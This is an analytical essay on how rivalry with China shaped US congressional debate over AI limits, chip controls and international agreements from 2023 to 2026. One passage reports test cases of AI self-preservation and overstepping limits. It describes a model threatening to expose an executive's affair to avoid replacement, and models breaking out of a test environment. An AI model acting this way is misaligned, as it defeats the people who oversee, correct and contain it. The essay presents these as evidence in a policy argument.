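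Clark's comparison works best for dangers to the customer. A driver will pay for a seat belt, but few people will pay more for a model because it refuses to help a stranger make a biological weapon. In September 2026 Clark's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours. So the heads of three leading companies now accept that safety may require slower progress.

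A pause delays every company at the frontier, but some rules delay hardly any, such as a duty to report dangerous incidents. When Senator Blumenthal proposed such a duty in July 2023, Amodei told him he saw no important trade-off with innovation.

American officials can also slow China down. Amodei argued at the same hearing that controls on the chip supply chain would give the United States "enough breathing room" to impose rigorous standards on its own companies without losing its lead. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now works for the AI Policy Network, made a similar point in 2025, saying that each country's speed matters only relative to the other's. Mahnken warned that export controls would not be sufficient, because Chinese industry would improve over time. If he is right, the breathing room is temporary, and the United States should write its standards while it has the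 lead.

### Will China limit its own companies?

Mahnken suspected that nobody in China was having a "parallel conversation" about the risks. Clark testified that the Chinese company DeepSeek tested its models for conformity with party doctrine and did no other safety work.

Two Chinese scholars gave Senator Sanders a different account in April 2026. Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University, described temporary rules for generative AI services, which the government updates as the technology changes, and safety commitments that Chinese companies had signed in 2025. Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, described a measure from ten ministries that restricts human-like AI services for children. Mahnken was therefore wrong if he meant that China ignores the subject. But the rules govern services and data, the companies' commitments are voluntary, and none of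 them limits how capable a Chinese model may become, which was Guthrie's concern.

Representative Casar answered Guthrie by arguing that an American pause would slow China even without China's agreement, because Chinese developers train their models on American ones. Much of the evidence for this reliance comes from people who want the United States to outcompete China. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, said DeepSeek had used "distilled" American models. Distillation means training a new model on the output of an existing one. Mahnken called China a "fast follower" whose innovation system draws on the work of others. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute wrote in testimony to the same committee that China's weaknesses in money, talent and chips increasingly force it to compete by illegitimate means (Mahmood 2026, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American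 AI Technology*).

If all this is true, a pause at the American frontier would leave Chinese developers with fewer new models to copy. But they could keep learning from the models American companies had already released, which would shrink the American lead. After that, their progress would depend on their own research and chips. Casar claims only that a pause would slow China, which is plausible. Keeping China from overtaking the United States would also require tight chip controls, and his bill with Sanders mentions export controls.

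Evidence that China relies on copying also makes it harder to argue that any American limit on AI is reckless, because a country that copies is less likely to race ahead when the leader slows down. Legislators who describe China as both a copier and a rival about to overtake the United States need to explain how it would go from copying to leading.

### Does the leader gain a lasting advantage?

In June 2025, Representative Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, argued most strongly that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century and set the rules for everyone else. He compared the contest to the race with Nazi Germany for the atomic bomb and wanted the same urgency as the Manhattan Project.

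The atomic bomb is a doubtful precedent for a lasting lead, since the Soviet Union tested its own four years after the United States did. Torres could reply that a superintelligent system might improve itself and widen the gap. That is possible, but self-improvement would also make the system harder to control.

Casar thinks winning the race would be worthless. "If you win the race, you fall off the edge of the cliff," he said in September 2026. In June 2025, Representative Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked witnesses whether a loss of control by any state, including the United States, could create an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. Her time ran out, so she asked for written answers.

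Clark had given the committee some evidence on this. Anthropic had its Claude Opus 4 model work as an assistant at a fictional company, with access to emails implying that a new system would soon replace it. The emails also showed that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. In some runs the model threatened to reveal the affair to avoid being replaced. Clark said models from every major AI laboratory behaved similarly in such tests, though nobody had yet seen this outside an extreme experiment. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code.

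These cases show that a company can build a capable system and fail to contain it, though they do not prove that a future system would overpower its makers. A government therefore cannot assume it will control a system just because its own companies build it first.

If an uncontrolled Chinese system could harm Americans, an American pause would leave that danger in place. Clark concluded that the United States should stay ahead, because "we can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China". Bengio wanted an agreement with China for much the same reason. Clark's approach depends on the United States keeping its lead and on American companies solving the control problem in time, while Bengio's depends on China complying with the agreement.

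### Can either country check the other?

At the July 2023 and June 2025 hearings, no legislator asked how the United States and China would check each other's compliance, though much of the case against an agreement depends on this. Beall came closest to discussing it when he told the House committee there could be room to talk to Beijing about guardrails for superintelligence "if we can figure out appropriate verification measures".

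Casar and the senators who signed the Van Hollen letter appeal to Cold War arms control. Their example shows that rivals can make agreements without trusting each other. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile launchers and used satellites to check compliance, while they went on competing in almost everything else. But satellite photographs, which could show missile silos, cannot show what the computers inside a data centre are doing.

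Moolenaar also asked Mahnken for lessons from the Cold War, but on how to keep technology from an enemy. Mahnken said export controls had slowed the spread of nuclear weapons because the technology was well defined and few people had the knowledge. AI is much less well defined, which makes both export controls and arms control harder.

Moolenaar's own Chip Security Act might help with verification. It would require companies to verify the location of advanced chips and to alert the government when they detect diversion. Its purpose is to stop smuggling, but a working system would also show American officials where many of the world's best chips were. They would still not know what the chips were running, and the system would not cover chips made in China. China would also presumably want equivalent information about American data centres.

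The rivalry argument is therefore strongest against limits that the United States adopts alone, such as the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill, and Guthrie was objecting to that kind of limit. Bengio had asked for rules that both governments accept, which are easier to defend. An alert channel or an exchange of testing methods is easier still, because neither would require an American company to slow down, and a legislator could accept all four premises of the rivalry argument and still support both.

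### China at the July 2023 hearing

The senators who heard Bengio and Russell in July 2023 discussed China first as a threat to the supply of chips. Senator Hawley asked Amodei where most chips were made, whether the United States should limit or ban components made in China, and what a successful Chinese invasion of Taiwan would do to AI production. Amodei said a very large share of chips passed through Taiwan at some stage. Russell said the United States would be in "a huge amount of trouble" if China invaded tomorrow, and added that, as he understood it, there were plans to sabotage the island's chip plants rather than let China have them.

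Hawley concluded that the United States had to think seriously about "strategic decoupling" from China throughout the supply chain. Amodei supported moving production to the United States faster. He said new plants might take five to seven years, while some of the dangerous uses of AI he feared were two or three years away.

When Blumenthal asked which countries were closest to the United States in AI, Russell put Britain first. He had been in China a month earlier and thought Americans had "slightly overstated" the threat it posed. He said Chinese laboratories were mostly building copies not nearly as good as the American originals, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. At an event for the top 50 Chinese AI start-ups, he had found that about 40 sold mainly to state security. He also thought the government was ruining a good academic sector by setting publication targets,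 and Blumenthal remarked that it was hard to build a superhuman thinking machine "if you don't allow humans to think".

Nobody at the hearing concluded from Russell's estimate that senators had time to regulate or that China had little to offer in a negotiation, though the estimate could have supported either conclusion.

Bengio still wanted China involved, because a rogue actor could otherwise escape one country's rules by working in another. "We need to agree with China on these safety measures," he told Blumenthal. To account for the rivalry, he proposed that the United States share safety rules with China but develop countermeasures only with allies.

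Senators asked many questions about protecting the country from China, but no senator objected to Bengio's proposal or asked what an agreement with China might contain or how to reach one. The transcript therefore doesn't show that rivalry led senators to reject the proposal.

### The House China committee in June 2025

The House Select Committee on the CCP announced in *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (2025) that its hearing would examine how America could outpace authoritarian regimes. Moolenaar opened the hearing by declaring "a new Cold War". The witnesses, Mahnken, Beall and Clark, were two policy specialists and a company executive, and no university scientist testified.

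The senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, played a clip from the film *The Matrix* in which people fight an army of machines. He warned that China would use human-level AI for surveillance and suppression, and said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be on the market "until we know it is safe". He was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to follow human values and the laws that apply to people. As an American law, the act could not by itself stop unsafe systems in China.

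Beall told the committee that the United States was in two races. One was with China for commercial, military and political power, and he wanted America to win it. The other was the race to superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time". If uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, he said, the United States should consider "a narrow dialogue with China" about reducing the risks.

A legislator who dislikes China can support cooperation on preventing loss of control of AI without seeming naive, because it addresses one danger and leaves the rest of the competition alone. But a government that waits until systems that could escape control are imminent may have too little time to negotiate, let alone build a way to check compliance. Beall partly addressed this problem by asking Congress for a classified programme to test models for loss of control. Officials could use the results to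 decide when to begin talks.

Of the fourteen members who asked questions, only Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked how to reach an international agreement. He said American norms would not be enough because the real concern was China, and he wanted "a Geneva convention-like agreement" to limit what adversaries might do with AI at the extremes. He asked Mahnken which norms should be non-negotiable.

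Mahnken replied that "we are so far from that at this point", because nobody knew how AI would develop. Moulton interrupted to ask for first steps instead. Mahnken suggested that the United States lead its allies and other like-minded countries towards a democratic approach, which would not include China, the country Moulton was asking about. Beall, answering as Moulton's time ran out, was more specific. He said Washington needed to know what it wanted in three areas: the effect of AI on the balance between nuclear powers, weapons that kill without human control, and superintelligence.

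The Geneva Conventions protect wounded soldiers, prisoners and civilians in war. Each side has a reason to comply because the enemy holds its people too, and mistreatment often becomes known. A rule about AI weapons might work similarly if their use left evidence on the battlefield, but a rule about training dangerous models would not, since training happens in private.

Later that week Moolenaar published his own framework for AI and foreign policy. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, it would ensure that countries benefiting from American AI refused to support Chinese military agreements or bases. Like the coalition in the Future of AI Innovation Act, the framework would involve cooperation with partners but exclude China.

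### Senator Sanders's panel in April 2026

On 29 April 2026, Senator Sanders held a panel, rather than a committee hearing, on international cooperation on AI. It lasted about 75 minutes and streamed live from the Capitol, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). The speakers were Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, and the two Chinese scholars, who joined by video. Most of the audience were congressional staff and progressive activists, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*.

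Krueger compared building superintelligence to "summoning an alien species" much smarter than people. He estimated that AI labs could build it within five years at their current pace. Zeng said there was no scientific evidence that anyone could keep such a system safe. He disagreed with Krueger about what might come later, and hoped that AI could become "super altruistic" if people also learned to treat other species better. The disagreement matters little for policy, because both men thought building superintelligence with current methods was dangerous.

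Xue told Sanders that international efforts on AI were fragmented and not very effective. He blamed uncertainty about the risks, geopolitics, and governments moving more slowly than the technology. He suggested that the United States and China work together on safety standards, safety technology and emergency protocols, because "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe". His answers are in *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance.

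Xue also called the US–China race an "inaccurate narrative", arguing that companies from other countries might lead one day. This is unconvincing as a description of 2026, when both governments treated AI as a source of national power, and he himself counted geopolitics among the obstacles. His proposal doesn't depend on the claim, since two countries can be in a race and still want to avoid the same accident. But the proposal gives neither country a way to confirm that the other is applying the standards.

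The criticism began before the panel met. In a post quoted by Responsible Statecraft, Treasury Secretary Bessent attacked Sanders for letting foreigners advise Americans on AI rules. He argued that the main danger was a global standard written by any country but the United States. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen also objected, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* reported that a *Washington Post* editorial had called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy. Representative Rick Crawford, the Republican chair of the House Intelligence Committee, said on Fox Business that Sanders was a threat to national security, according to the news aggregator Particle News.

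Fox News pointed out that Xue chairs an AI governance committee backed by China's science ministry, and that Zeng has ties to it. These ties are a good reason for caution about their description of Chinese regulation, since they helped write the principles behind it, but a weaker reason to dismiss their warnings about superintelligence, which the two North American professors shared. People with such ties may also know better than outsiders what Beijing would accept.

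Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones. Within weeks the two presidents agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, and in September Bessent himself proposed the alert channel. Bessent may not have changed his mind, because a warning channel does not let China set any standard. But by then the administration accepted that at least some AI dangers were worth discussing with Beijing.

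In April, Responsible Statecraft described Sanders as the only prominent politician calling for serious international cooperation on the dangers of AI. By the end of September, twenty-nine House Democrats and seventeen senators had signed letters asking for talks or an agreement. Xi's visit gave them an occasion to write, so their signatures don't prove that the panel persuaded anyone.

### Divisions within the parties

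Like Torres, Democratic Representative André Carson of Indiana argued from rivalry. He opened the China committee's follow-up hearing in April 2026 by saying that the stakes of the competition "could not be higher". Many Democrats want both competition and talks. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 to approve a bill to track advanced chips. Six months later the committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, led the House letter asking for a dialogue with China.

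Some Republicans fear the technology. At the June 2025 hearing, Representative Neal Dunn of Florida asked Clark whether he should worry that his own computer could turn on him and use his banking data. Clark said no, because American companies study such behaviour and publish what they find. Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt "a lot better". Dusty Johnson, who had worried about losing speed, said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many members.

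Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, feared both China and AI itself. He asked Beall what red line the United States could not allow China to cross. Beall named the point at which an AI system can build its own successors, a line that American companies could cross just as easily. Moran agreed that this line was critical and repeated that the country had to win the race. In November 2026 he became a co-chair of a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer. According to Lau and colleagues, its members want to curb the dangers of AI without giving up American leadership.

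Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, went against her own Speaker in September 2026 by calling for a special session on AI. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, has called AI one of the most dangerous technologies in history. Tegmark joked about a "Bernie to Bannon coalition", according to Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026). So far its members agree more about the danger of AI than about China. Hawley and Blackburn, for example, have proposed restricting AI in fields such as medicine and banking, which the US could do without an international agreement.

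### How far chip controls got

Bills that would keep chips from China got further in 2026 than bills on cooperation. After the unanimous House committee vote on chip tracking, Senator Roger Wicker, the Republican chair of the Armed Services Committee, agreed to include Senator Tom Cotton's similar bill in a package of amendments to the NDAA for fiscal year 2027. The same package included Senator Ricketts's bill on chipmaking equipment, which Schumer also sponsored.

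The defence bill then stalled until after the elections. In November a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia, involving a suspected Chinese intelligence asset, increased support for the controls. Lawmakers circulated new versions of several bills, one of which would permanently bar companies from selling China their most advanced chips or giving Chinese users remote access to them. Speaker Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both favoured including chip restrictions in the final defence bill, but as of 1 December lawmakers had not settled the wording.

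Johnson's position is consistent with his September warning. He opposed rushed rules that might slow American AI developers, but supported rules that would slow Chinese ones, even at a cost to American chipmakers. Rivalry with China was therefore an argument for some kinds of regulation as well as against others.

Bills on cooperation had less success. The Future of AI Innovation Act got through committee in 2024 and then lapsed, and its new version and the superintelligence ban were still in committee in late 2026. The comparison is partly unfair, because chip controls build on powers the government already uses and the NDAA is a natural place for measures against a military rival. A ban on superintelligence would create a new department and stop some companies' main line of research.

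### Did rivalry stop any bill?

Rivalry with China clearly changed the text of one bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, to which the Senate Commerce Committee added a bar on China. But there is no good evidence that the rivalry argument stopped a bill on cooperation. No such bill reached a floor vote, where opponents would have had to give their reasons, and the main reported objections to the 2024 bill were to the US AI Safety Institute and Biden's executive order.

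Industry pressure is another possible explanation, but only for some of the cases. The 2024 bill failed even though technology companies and trade groups supported it. In September 2026 groups representing major AI companies and suppliers lobbied hard against the chip bills, with Anthropic as the main exception, according to Roll Call. Republican leaders still put the bills in the defence package. Companies had more success with the president. Although he called AI a race with China, his administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

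Party control probably mattered more than rivalry with China for the requests of 2026. Republicans ran both chambers, no Republican signed either of the two September letters, and Trump dismissed warnings of AI catastrophe as a "hoax". A committee chair who agreed with him could decline to schedule a bill. Party control explains less about 2024, when Democrats controlled the Senate and their majority leader was a sponsor of the bill that lapsed.

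Congress was also short of time. When members returned on 14 September 2026, the House had four legislative days left before the campaign, and responsibility for AI was split among several committees. Guthrie said that a bipartisan bill on AI guardrails might have to wait until 2027, because he did not want to rush one through after the elections and get it wrong. Both his objection to limiting America and his worry about haste led him to wait, so his inaction doesn't show which mattered more.

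Rivalry with China helped the chip bills, which also had support from both parties and a place in the defence package, but Congress had still not finished them by 1 December. A bill on cooperation without those advantages could easily have failed even if nobody in Congress had mentioned China.
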